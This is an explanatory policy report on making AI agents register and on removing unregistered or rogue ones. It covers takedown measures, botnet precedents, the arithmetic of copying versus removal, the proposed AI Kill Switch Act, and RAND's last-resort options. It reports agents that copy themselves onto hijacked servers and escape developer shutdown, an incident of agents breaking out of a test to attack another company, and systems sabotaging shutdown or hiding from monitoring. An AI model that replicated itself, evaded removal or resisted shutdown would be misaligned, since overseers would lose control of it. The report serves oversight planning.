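In a shared system, one careless registry would weaken the checks in every participating country. If it sold entries without checking who bought them, every country would admit the buyers. If it took three days to revoke a bad agent's credential after a complaint, the agent could use that credential in all thirty countries in the meantime. Countries could respond by keeping the right to block a single foreign agent immediately, which would be much fairer than rejecting every agent from the registry that had let it in.

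Recognising a credential also doesn't settle who may learn the operator's name. If the shop's country and the registry's country disagree about when to reveal it, the shop could confirm that the signature is valid and the registry is known, but still not find out whom to sue. An agreement would have to cover requests for names, the preservation of logs and the enforcement of judgments as well as credentials, and it would bind only the countries that signed it.

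## How could an unregistered agent be shut out once it is found?

An agent needs accounts, money, a computer and a connection to keep working, and different organisations control each of these. Responses range from those that affect a single agent within minutes to those that can cut off a whole country.

### Responses in order of reach

Suppose a bank traces a series of fake invoices to an unregistered agent on a rented server. The table lists the possible responses, with rough estimates of how long each would take if the organisations involved were ready to act. Waiting for a court order could add days or weeks.

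| Response | Who can order it | How fast it works | What else it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revoke the credential | The registrar, or a regulator with legal power over it | Seconds to hours, depending on how often services check | Every instance that shares the credential |
| Close accounts | The platform, under its own terms, or a court | Minutes | The account holder's own access |
| Freeze payments | The bank or payment firm, or a court | Minutes to hours | Wages, rent and other payments from the same account |
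| Stop the computing | The hosting company, or a court | Minutes | Other programs on the same machine |
| Seize domains | Usually a court, through the company that manages the name | Hours to about two days, as old records expire | Every website and email address under the name |
| Filter traffic | A court or government, through access providers | Hours to days | Other websites at the same internet address |
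| Disconnect part of the network | A national government | Minutes to days | Banks, hospitals and businesses in the area |

Revoking a credential would not stop the invoicing agent, which never had one. Closing its email account would interrupt the invoices only until it opened another. Freezing the bank account that receives the money would probably hurt the operator more, although no bank can freeze Bitcoin payments.

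Stopping the server ends that copy of the agent, and the hosting company can keep the disk as evidence. But if the agent hijacked the server from someone else, switching it off may halt that victim's business.

The wider responses have cut off bystanders before. In June 2014, a US court let Microsoft take over more than 20 domains belonging to No-IP, a small company whose service criminals had used to control infected computers, without first hearing from No-IP. Microsoft meant to block only the criminals, but No-IP said that about 1.8 million customers lost service. Microsoft returned the domains within days. In August 2022, Austrian internet providers blocked several of Cloudflare's IP addresses to comply with a copyright ruling, which also made unrelated websites at those addresses unreachable.

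A government that controls a few large internet providers can disconnect networks quickly. In January 2011 Egypt's government ordered the country's large providers to cut off access. Most Egyptian networks went offline in about half an hour and stayed offline for five days.

### What happened to Conficker and Emotet

Botnets, networks of hijacked computers, offer the best evidence of how removal works on a large scale. Conficker, a program that spread through a flaw in Windows, appeared in November 2008. Estimates of its size ranged from about 5 million to 15 million machines. Every day, infected machines generated 250 domain names and checked them for new instructions, so Conficker's controllers needed to register only one. In February 2009, Microsoft, security companies and the organisations that manage domain names announced a joint effort to register or block the names first.

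The controllers then released a version that generated 50,000 names a day across more than 100 national domains. The defenders had less than a month to persuade registries around the world to cooperate before the new lists took effect on 1 April. They blocked most of the names, but the new version could also pass updates directly from one infected machine to another, and some machines received an update that way in April.

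Blocking the names also left the program on people's computers. Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten found in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (2015) that nearly a million machines were still infected six years later, although the controllers had abandoned them. National centres that helped people clean their computers had made no visible difference.

The Emotet botnet spread through email attachments, and its owners sold other criminals access to the computers it infected. The US Justice Department counted more than 1.6 million infected machines between April 2020 and January 2021. Police from eight countries, working with the EU agencies Europol and Eurojust, took over Emotet's control servers in late January 2021. The takeover took days, but German police had been investigating since August 2018. The police then used the servers to send infected machines a file that uninstalled Emotet on 25 April. Emotet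 returned that November with the help of another botnet, TrickBot, and by March 2022 the telecoms company Lumen had counted about 130,000 newly infected machines.

Both takedowns worked as well as they did because the infected machines depended on outside instructions. An agent with its own copy of a model can choose its next step without a control server, and it has no reason to install a removal file from the police. But a capable model is far larger than a botnet program and needs much more computing power, so the owner of a hijacked machine is more likely to notice it.

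### The race between copying and removal

Removal can succeed even if it misses some copies, as long as people remove copies faster than they multiply. Suppose that, on average, each copy starts a new one every 10 days and people remove it after 7 days. Each copy then starts an average of 7 ÷ 10 = 0.7 new copies, so 1,000 copies produce 700, then 490, then 343. If removal takes 20 days, each copy starts an average of 20 ÷ 10 = 2 new copies, and 1,000 copies produce 2,000, then 4,000, then 8,000.

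Putting dates on this requires an assumption about when people find copies. If every copy faces the same chance of removal each day, the number left after *t* days is roughly:

*N* = 1,000 × *e*^((1/10 − 1/*L*) × *t*)

Here *L* is the average life of a copy in days. After 90 days, about 21 copies remain if *L* is 7, but there are about 90,000 if *L* is 20.

The calculation assumes that copies never run short of machines, that the copying rate stays constant, and that nobody restarts a copy from a backup or releases new ones. Emotet's return shows that the last of these assumptions can fail. The calculation also assumes that all copies are equally easy to remove, which is probably the least realistic assumption. If 80% of copies land on well-run servers and last 5 days, while 20% land on neglected machines and last 60 days, the average life is (0.8 × 5) + (0.2 × 60) = 16 days. Each copy then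 leaves 1.6 successors, so the population grows even though most copies are gone within a week.

Slowing the copying helps as much as speeding up removal. If customer checks at cloud companies made a copy take 25 days to find each new machine, and removal took 20 days, each copy would produce only 0.8 successors on average. This is a good argument for such checks even if some copies avoid them by breaking into machines. Nobody knows the real copying rate, because tests of self-replication have measured whether models can complete the steps, not how often a copy would reproduce in the wild.

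### The AI Kill Switch Act

The AI Kill Switch Act (U.S. Congress, 2026) would require companies running the largest AI systems to keep the ability to stop them, and would let the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) order the companies to do so. Anadolu Agency explains that a company would carry out the order itself, and the government would have no switch of its own or direct access to the servers. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

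A system is covered if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices, the company offers it to others through a hosted service or a programming interface, and the company earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Personal, academic and non-commercial uses are exempt. DHS would act through its cybersecurity agency and update these definitions every year.

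Each covered company would need to be able to stop its model from answering requests, cut off users, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. DHS would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the model, reducing its computing power, disabling one capability or moving customers to an earlier version. Suspending an account is the most useful of these against an unregistered agent, because everybody else can keep using the model.

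DHS could issue an emergency order once it determined that a "covered incident" had occurred. These include cases where a system sabotages a lawful shutdown instruction, hides its actions from monitoring, causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage through unintended conduct, or pursues a goal its developer or operator didn't intend. Read literally, the last category could cover fairly trivial misbehaviour, so the requirement that an order be proportionate to the incident is an important limit.

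The company would have to obey as soon as practicable, preserve the model weights and activity records, notify users where it could, and confirm to DHS that it had complied. DHS would then verify compliance by audit, inspection or similar means. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident, which seems slow for a problem that might require an emergency order.

Breaking the rules could cost up to $2 million a day, and defying an emergency order up to $20 million a day. A company that only just met the revenue test would earn about $1.4 million a day from its system, so the higher penalty would be about 15 times its daily revenue. For a company earning $50 billion a year, it would be about 15% of daily revenue. A very large company could afford to delay complying, although DHS could also ask the Attorney General to take it to court.

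The bill might not have covered the attack that prompted it, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out. An incident counts only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", where red-teaming means deliberately searching for a system's flaws. The Hugging Face attack began in an internal test and involved a model that OpenAI hadn't released. A government lawyer could argue that the agents were no longer in a test once they broke into another company's servers, since the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment. Congress could remove the doubt by making the bill cover anything a system does beyond the test's boundary.

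In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants a vote before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and a Republican colleague, Brett Guthrie, also supports a kill-switch requirement, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option*. If the bill lapses, its prospects in the House may improve, because Lieu joins the Democratic leadership there in January. The Democrats also won majorities in both chambers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). President Trump could still veto the bill. In September he dismissed AI executives' calls for a slowdown and called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

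### Copies outside the developer's machines

A developer can stop a model only on computers it controls. Suppose DHS orders a developer to shut down a model with 1,000 running instances. The developer runs 900 of them, a cloud company runs 60 under licence, and 40 run on private machines whose owners downloaded or stole the weights. The developer can stop its 900 within minutes and tell the cloud company to stop its 60. It cannot stop the other 40, because they never contact its servers. If each of those started a new copy every 10 days and ran for 20 days, there would be 1,000 instances again in about nine weeks.

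The order works much better against an agent that uses the developer's hosted model. That agent stops working when the developer closes the account, even if its instructions and tools are on a computer in another country. But its operator can then connect it to a different model, perhaps a downloaded one.

The bill's definitions leave a similar gap. They may not cover a developer that only publishes weights for download, because it doesn't run a service. A person running a private copy is very unlikely to earn $500 million from it. DHS would have to consider how developers release their weights when it updated the definitions, so it could try to cover more developers.

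California has run into the same difficulty. A report its government published in November 2026, with recommendations for a state shutdown power, concedes that models already running on independent outside servers are hard to disable, according to Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*. The report recommends that developers plan with cloud companies how to contain a dangerous system, and that independent experts regularly test whether models can resist a shutdown or copy parts of themselves elsewhere. Such planning could deal with the 60 licensed instances in the example, but the other 40 would require separate action by hosting companies, access providers or the police in whatever countries the machines were in.

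### RAND's study of last resorts

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Michael Vermeer (2025) of RAND, an American research organisation, examined three options the United States could use alone and at short notice if a rogue AI had spread around the world and threatened humanity or the government's survival. He found serious problems with all three. He worked from existing technical research and ran no experiments. He left out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, so his findings don't apply to ordinary takedowns.

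One option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground to produce electromagnetic pulses that damage electronics. At its strongest, such a pulse reaches 50,000 volts per metre, enough to induce 500 volts across a one-centimetre antenna and destroy small components attached to it. But a windowless building with metal siding weakens the field about tenfold, and many large computing sites may have similar protection. Each explosion would produce a strong field over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land, or 15 million square kilometres, would take about 150 explosions. The pulses could wreck power grids that people need to survive, and other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for an attack and retaliate.

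Another option is to shut down the internet, which Vermeer thinks the United States could attempt in three ways:

- It could make the largest networks stop announcing the routes that traffic follows. This would require control of nearly all of them at once, and many are outside the country.
- It could disable the 13 root servers at the top of the domain name system. Nine of the 12 organisations that run them are American, but other servers keep copies of their records, so most lookups would continue for about a day. An AI could also use numerical addresses and avoid names altogether.
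- It could physically disconnect the places where networks meet. There are more than 1,500 of these exchange points. Disabling the busiest 10 to 20, along with important undersea cables, would probably disrupt most traffic without stopping it all.

Even a successful internet shutdown would only contain the AI. People would still have to find and remove every copy, coordinating the work without the internet while hospitals, banks and utilities struggled to operate.

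The last option is to release other software against the rogue AI. Vermeer describes "digital vermin", programs that would copy themselves onto the same machines and use up the computing power, and "hunter/killer" AIs that would find and delete the rogue. He considers these relatively more likely to work but highly speculative. A hunter could use whole data centres, while the rogue would have to steal its computing power. But the hunter might need as much independence as the rogue to win, and people could then lose control of it too.

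He concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable, that governments should agree on a response before a crisis, and that prevention matters most. His argument for planning ahead seems particularly strong. Many of the obstacles he describes come from assuming that one country must act alone, and the defenders in the Conficker case made the progress they did because registries in many countries cooperated.

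### Wrongful shutdowns and appeals

An order to cut off some users can end up cutting off everyone if the company receiving it can't tell its users apart. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic said it couldn't reliably verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The department lifted the restrictions later that month. A register of verified operators might have let Anthropic keep serving some customers, but only if the register recorded their nationality.

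Officials might also act against the wrong party, which is more likely when agents work through hijacked computers. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played the president's security advisers during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and reports that working out who was responsible emerged as a key need.

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company would have 48 hours to ask DHS to reconsider an order, which would stay in force in the meantime. DHS would have five days to decide, and the request would count as refused if DHS did not respond. A company that filed at the last moment could therefore wait seven days from the order for a first answer. If the order shut its system down completely, a company that just met the revenue test would lose about $9.6 million in that time, and the bill provides no compensation. A company could also go to a federal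 appeals court within 60 days of the order.

It makes sense to keep the order in force during an appeal, because if the number of copies grew by 5% a day, as in the 20-day removal example, it would rise by 42% in those seven days. But the bill doesn't specify when an order should end, and only the company can appeal. A hospital that relied on the model would get at most a notice, although DHS would have to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when it wrote the rules.

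California's proposal has stronger limits. An order would take effect immediately, but a developer could ask a court to suspend it, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and withdraw the order once the immediate danger had passed. The state's emergency office would investigate after every order. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the power is meant for cases in which a company refuses to act. Gillian Hadfield, who has also proposed registering agents, was on the panel that made the recommendations, which have no legal force unless the state legislature adopts them.

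Both proposals deal with large developers. A hobbyist whose registrar wrongly cancels an agent's credential would need something simpler and cheaper than a federal appeals court. A registration law could let the registrar suspend an agent at once, with the suspension lapsing after a few days unless the registrar produced evidence. That would reverse the federal bill's rule that silence counts as a refusal. It seems reasonable for an agent that buys printers, since a few more days of its mistakes would usually do limited harm, but much less reasonable for one that is copying itself.

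## What have similar registration rules achieved elsewhere?

Governments have barred unregistered phone companies, trading firms, drones and SIM cards from networks and markets, and have restricted some software bots. Where a rule required somebody to refuse unregistered actors, most honest ones registered, sometimes within months. There is much less evidence that these rules reduced crime or nuisance.

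### American phone companies

The closest precedent for barring unregistered AI agents is the American campaign against robocalls, which are calls that a machine dials or that play a recorded message. Many are lawful, such as pharmacy reminders, but fraudsters also use them and often display a false number. The TRACED Act of 2019 required the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephones, to make phone companies digitally sign their calls. The FCC also created a register of the companies.

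The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026) explains the signing system, STIR/SHAKEN. The company that puts a call onto the network attaches a signed message containing its own name, the caller's number and a grade. An A means the company knows the customer and knows that the customer has the right to use that number. A B means it knows only the customer, and a C means it can vouch for neither. The company that delivers the call checks the signature with a public key. To sign calls, a company must get a token from a central administrator and exchange it for a certificate from one of 11 approved issuers. Certificates expire, so a company that loses its token can't keep signing indefinitely.

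The register, called the Robocall Mitigation Database, opened in April 2021. Phone companies must file details of their business and their plans for stopping illegal calls. A company may accept calls directly from another only if the other is in the database, and the FCC can remove companies from it. Emergency calls must still go through. Arbel and colleagues propose a similar refusal duty for AI agents.

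The scheme is small because it registers operators. Callers don't have to register, but their phone companies are supposed to know who they are. In April 2026 the database held 10,872 filings, while the country had 471 million phone connections at the last count, or about 43,000 for each filing.

### How many calls carry a signature

TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026) found that 54.8% of calls arrived with a signature, the highest share the company has recorded. The share was 42.3% in April, according to its *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from April 2026* (2026). TransNexus sells call-signing software and measures the calls its own customers receive, so the national share may differ. The share is probably much higher among the largest carriers. TNS (2025), another supplier, reported that 84% of traffic between seven of them was signed and verified in the first half of 2025.

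Signatures go missing mainly because the system works only on networks that use internet technology. When a call crosses an older network, the signature is lost, and the receiving company can't tell whether the call was ever signed. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from December 2025* raised the suspicion that some companies deliberately send calls over old equipment to hide that they had signed them.

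A signature is also weak evidence that a call is honest. In August 2026, robocalls made up 1.6% of calls graded A and 7.8% of those graded C, so the grades are somewhat informative. But the ten companies with the highest share of robocalls among their signed calls gave an A to 71% of the calls they signed. Each company grades its own customers, and a company that makes money from robocallers has no reason to give them lower grades.

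The signatures have been more useful for identifying who is responsible. STI-GA (2026), the industry body that governs the signing system, says they make it faster to trace a call to the company that originated it. Tracing has shown that illegal calls are concentrated among a few carriers. The FCC quotes an analysis by the conferencing company ZipDX in which 25 carriers accounted for 80% of the illegal calls examined.

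Other companies should be able to block so few culprits, but many keep taking their calls because they earn money from the traffic. Consumer advocates told the FCC that SK Teleco kept sending scam calls through other networks even though repeated traces had warned those networks about it. The refusal duty didn't require them to stop taking its calls while SK Teleco remained in the database. The FCC removed it in June 2026. A duty to refuse unregistered AI agents could have the same flaw if networks only have to check registration and can lawfully ignore everything else they know about an agent.

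### Phone companies the FCC has removed

For its first few years, the database was easy to enter. Companies had to upload a plan for preventing robocalls, but some uploaded a tax form or other unrelated papers instead. One filing used the personal details of somebody who had nothing to do with the company. The database accepted these filings, and the FCC had to find and remove them afterwards.

The FCC began removing companies from its Robocall Mitigation Database on a large scale in August 2025, when it removed 185 and then over 1,200 more (FCC, 2025). The FCC's *Improving the Effectiveness of the Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026) puts the total removed since January 2025 at over 1,400, in a database of about 11,000 filings. On 2 September 2026, the FCC removed another 14 companies and gave the rest of the industry two days to start blocking their calls (FCC, 2026).

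Those totals don't show how many robocallers lost access. The FCC removed most of the companies because their filings lacked required information, so some may have been small or inactive firms that neglected their paperwork. After an FCC order in December 2024 listed more than 2,000 defective filings, STI-GA searched its own system for the companies and found only 52 possible matches. By the end of 2025, only seven companies had lost their signing tokens because the FCC deleted their filings. In the same year, 99 lost theirs for not paying fees, and 40 of those later paid and got them back.

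Removed companies can also return. STI-GA says some refiled soon after removal and worked with the FCC to correct their filings, which is how the system should treat an honest mistake. Others come back under a new name. The FCC linked One Owl Telecom to two companies it had already warned, with different names but the same staff, internet addresses and customers. It also suspects that some people keep "dummy filings" in the database, entries for companies that don't operate yet, so that a banned company can switch to one and resume carrying calls almost immediately.

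A banned company can register again under a new name for little money. The smallest companies pay $450 a year to take part in the signing system, and the database's planned annual fee is $100. The FCC has therefore asked whether applicants should have to provide a letter of credit, which is a bank's promise to pay if the company doesn't. The bank would look into the applicant before issuing the letter, and a banned company would need a new letter for each new name. The FCC hasn't settled on an amount, but it is considering an exemption for firms that have operated for three years. That would spare most honest companies and leave the cost with newcomers. The operators of a registry for AI agents would face the same choice, but nearly all of their applicants would be newcomers.

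The FCC is also trying to enforce the duty to refuse calls from companies that aren't in the database. In April 2026 it proposed to fine Voxbeam Telecommunications for carrying calls from an unlisted foreign company. Without such cases, phone companies could accept calls from unlisted companies as they would from any other.

The scheme has caused some trouble for honest companies too. The administrator of the signing system checks applicants against FCC databases, which were out of date or offline during the long federal shutdown of 2025, so new companies had to wait until the government reopened. In March 2026 the FCC was still dealing with 35 companies it had removed and then provisionally let back in while they repaired their filings.

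### Did unwanted calls fall?

In February 2021, a few months before the signing deadline, Americans received 4.6 billion robocalls, an average of more than 159 million a day (Morris, 2021, *Robocalls spike to pre-pandemic levels*). By July 2026, the daily average had fallen about 12%, to 139.3 million, for a monthly total of 4.35 billion (ConsumerAffairs, 2026). Both sets of figures come from YouMail, a call-blocking company that extrapolates from calls to its own users (Enterprise Security Tech, 2026). They include wanted calls as well as scams.

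The monthly totals between those two dates make it hard to credit the database with the fall. YouMail's *U.S. Consumers Received Just Under 3.8 Billion Robocalls in October 2025* (2025) shows that the monthly total dropped by 24% between April and October 2025. The mass removals came in August, four months into the decline, so they may have prolonged it but can't have started it. The total rose by more than 15% between October and the following July, although the removed companies were supposedly still shut out. July's calls included 2.13 billion telemarketing and suspected scam calls, up 5.7% from June.

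Americans received 48.7 billion robocalls in the year to July 2026, the fewest in any 12-month period since September 2022. Automated calling has become cheaper, so signing and removal may well have kept the number from growing, but nobody can observe how many calls Americans would have received without them.

### European securities trading

The European rule on trading firms produced the quickest compliance of any case here. From 3 January 2018, an EU investment firm could not carry out a reportable trade for a client eligible for a Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) until the client had one. Brokers summed this up as "no LEI, no trade". An LEI is a 20-character code that identifies a company or other organisation in a public worldwide database. Individuals use other identifiers, such as a passport or national number.

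The number of codes worldwide rose from about half a million in mid-2017 to about a million by early 2018. Much of the increase came in the last few weeks before the deadline, which many clients were still going to miss. On 20 December 2017 the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the EU's market regulators, allowed a six-month grace period. Brokers could trade for a client without a code if they first collected the documents needed to apply for one on the client's behalf. ESMA let the grace period end in July 2018, saying coverage had improved significantly.

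The worldwide count doesn't show what share of European traders had a code on any given date. But the rule's design made evasion difficult. Brokers must send regulators a report of each trade, and automatic checks reject reports without a valid code. Brokers who break the rule also risk losing their licences. For clients, a code costs about €50 to €100 a year, a trivial expense compared with being unable to trade.

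The codes were meant to help regulators spot market abuse by showing who was behind each trade. They make it easier to group one company's trades, but there seems to be no good measurement of whether abuse fell. Keeping the entries current has proved harder than getting companies to join. About a third of codes worldwide have lapsed because their holders didn't renew them. EU reporting rules generally let a client keep trading on a lapsed code, so the duty to refuse trades applied mainly to clients with no code.

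### Drones in the United States

American drone owners must register with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) if they fly for work or if the drone weighs at least 250 grams. A registered drone must normally have Remote ID, which broadcasts an identifier and the drone's position over Wi-Fi or Bluetooth. Most new models also broadcast the pilot's position. The Remote ID rule took effect for pilots in September 2023, but the FAA delayed enforcement until 16 March 2024 because many people couldn't get the equipment in time.

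No one is required to block an unregistered drone from taking off. Manufacturers are the closest thing to a checkpoint, because they must build Remote ID into most new drones for the American market. After the sale, enforcement depends on the police noticing a drone and checking for its Remote ID signal.

In June 2024 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that state and local police knew little about Remote ID or how to use it. An officer with a suitable phone app can pick up the broadcast, but it contains no name, so the officer needs the FAA's registration records to get one. GAO found that the FAA was working on giving police direct access to those records but had no definite plan or timetable for finishing. GAO also warned that a short-range broadcast wouldn't support some of the air-traffic uses people had hoped for.

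The FAA doesn't appear to have published a compliance rate, and one would be difficult to calculate because drones that broadcast nothing are the hardest to count. There is also no reliable estimate of the effect on dangerous flying. The main shortcoming for now is that the government built the identifier before giving police a practical way to look it up. An agent registry could easily repeat this mistake if websites could read an agent's identifier but victims couldn't get the operator's name.

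### Compulsory SIM registration

Well over a hundred countries require people to show identification before they can use a prepaid SIM card. If someone doesn't register, the mobile network must refuse to activate the card or cut it off. Each country has only a handful of networks, so governments can enforce this duty if they choose to.

Nigeria has enforced its SIM registration rules against both networks and users. In 2015 its regulator fined the network MTN $5.2 billion, roughly $1,000 a line, for failing to disconnect about 5.2 million unregistered lines. MTN later settled for about a third of that. In April 2022 the government ordered networks to block outgoing calls from lines not linked to a national identity number. The order affected about 73 million lines, more than a third of the country's total. Many belonged to people who had bought their SIM cards legally but had not managed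 to get an identity number, or whose records did not match.

In the Philippines, people had registered about 114 million of roughly 168 million SIM cards by the final deadline in July 2023. Networks deactivated the other 54 million. Fewer people than that lost service, because many of the cards were spare or abandoned. But the government couldn't easily tell those cards from ones used by people who lacked documents.

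The evidence on whether SIM registration reduces crime is poor. The GSMA, which represents mobile networks, found no empirical evidence in 2016 that compulsory registration directly reduces crime. Its members bear the cost of registration, so it has an interest in that finding, but governments have published little to contradict it. Mexico started a register of mobile phone users in 2009 and abandoned it within about three years. Reported extortion calls rose by 40% and kidnappings by 8% between 2009 and 2010. Registration did not prevent these increases, but organised crime was growing in Mexico anyway, so the figures don't show that registration made things worse. Mexico began a new registration drive in January 2026.

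Criminals can get around SIM registration rules by stealing phones, paying someone else to register a card, or using false documents. Philippine investigators told a Senate hearing in September 2023 that they had registered a SIM card with an identity document showing a monkey's face. The networks had collected the required document, but nobody had checked the picture.

### Ticket bots and undisclosed bots

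Two American laws deal with software directly. Neither has a register, so they are precedents for controlling bots without one.

The Better Online Ticket Sales Act of 2016 forbids people to get around ticket sellers' limits, for example by using software to buy hundreds of seats when each customer may buy six. The FTC brought its first cases in January 2021, more than four years after the law passed. Three ticket brokers agreed to penalties of $31 million but paid only $3.7 million because they couldn't afford the rest.

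In August 2025 the FTC sued a fourth broker, Key Investment Group, accusing it of using thousands of Ticketmaster accounts, including 49 to buy 273 tickets to one Taylor Swift concert. A month later the FTC sued Ticketmaster and its owner, Live Nation, alleging that the companies knowingly let brokers exceed ticket limits because the companies earned fees on resales. That makes five federal cases in the law's first nine years. Few online checkpoints are as concentrated as Ticketmaster, but if the FTC is right, the company had a financial reason not to enforce the limits.

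California's bot disclosure law, in force since July 2019, makes it illegal to hide a bot's artificial identity in order to deceive somebody into a purchase or influence their vote. An operator can comply by disclosing that the bot is a bot. The law does not require websites to detect or refuse bots, and it gives victims no new right to sue. There seem to have been no public enforcement actions under it, and nobody has measured how many bots comply.

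### Which of these conditions apply to AI agents?

Three differences between the cases help to explain their results. Refusal is easier to enforce when a few organisations control entry and have something to lose. A ban lasts longer when a new identity is expensive. An actor that stays in one place is easier to find and punish.

| Case | Few checkpoints? | Costly identities? | Does the actor stay in one place? |
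|---|---|---|---|
| US phone companies | Partly: about 11,000 filers, though a few large carriers dominate | No: a new company name is cheap | Partly: the firm can change its name and country |
| EU trading firms | Yes: licensed brokers | Partly: the code is cheap, but the client must be a real legal entity | Mostly: it has accounts, assets and official records |
| US drones | No: nobody controls take-off | Partly: registration is cheap, but each drone costs money | Yes, during a flight |
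| SIM cards | Yes: a handful of networks | Partly: documents can be false or borrowed | Mostly: the phone connects to nearby masts |
| Ticket bots | Yes: a few large sellers | No: accounts cost almost nothing | No |
| Bots under California's law | No | No | No |
| AI agents | For payments and large-scale computing, but not for the open web | Only if the registry verifies operators or charges a deposit | No, although a company that runs agents usually does |

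AI agents as a whole look most like ticket bots. They can move, copy themselves and open new accounts, and they can reach most websites without going through anyone who has a duty to stop them. Registration rules are easier to enforce even on the phone network. A phone company can check a short list of suppliers because it accepts calls from other companies it is connected to and usually has a contract with, whereas a website accepts requests from any computer in the world.

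Agents that belong to established companies and make payments are closer to European trading firms. The company has assets and a legal identity, the payment passes through a licensed bank or card firm, and the agent can't buy anything if its payments fail. A rule limited to those agents could plausibly reach high compliance within a year or so, perhaps after a grace period like ESMA's. Regulators would still need to require renewal, or much of the register would soon be out of date.

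Phone companies are the best comparison for agents whose operators are real businesses but may be small, new or dishonest. Their experience suggests checking each application before registering an operator and charging for each new name. It also suggests requiring checkpoints to act on what they know about registered operators, since the worst robocallers had valid filings and signed their calls.
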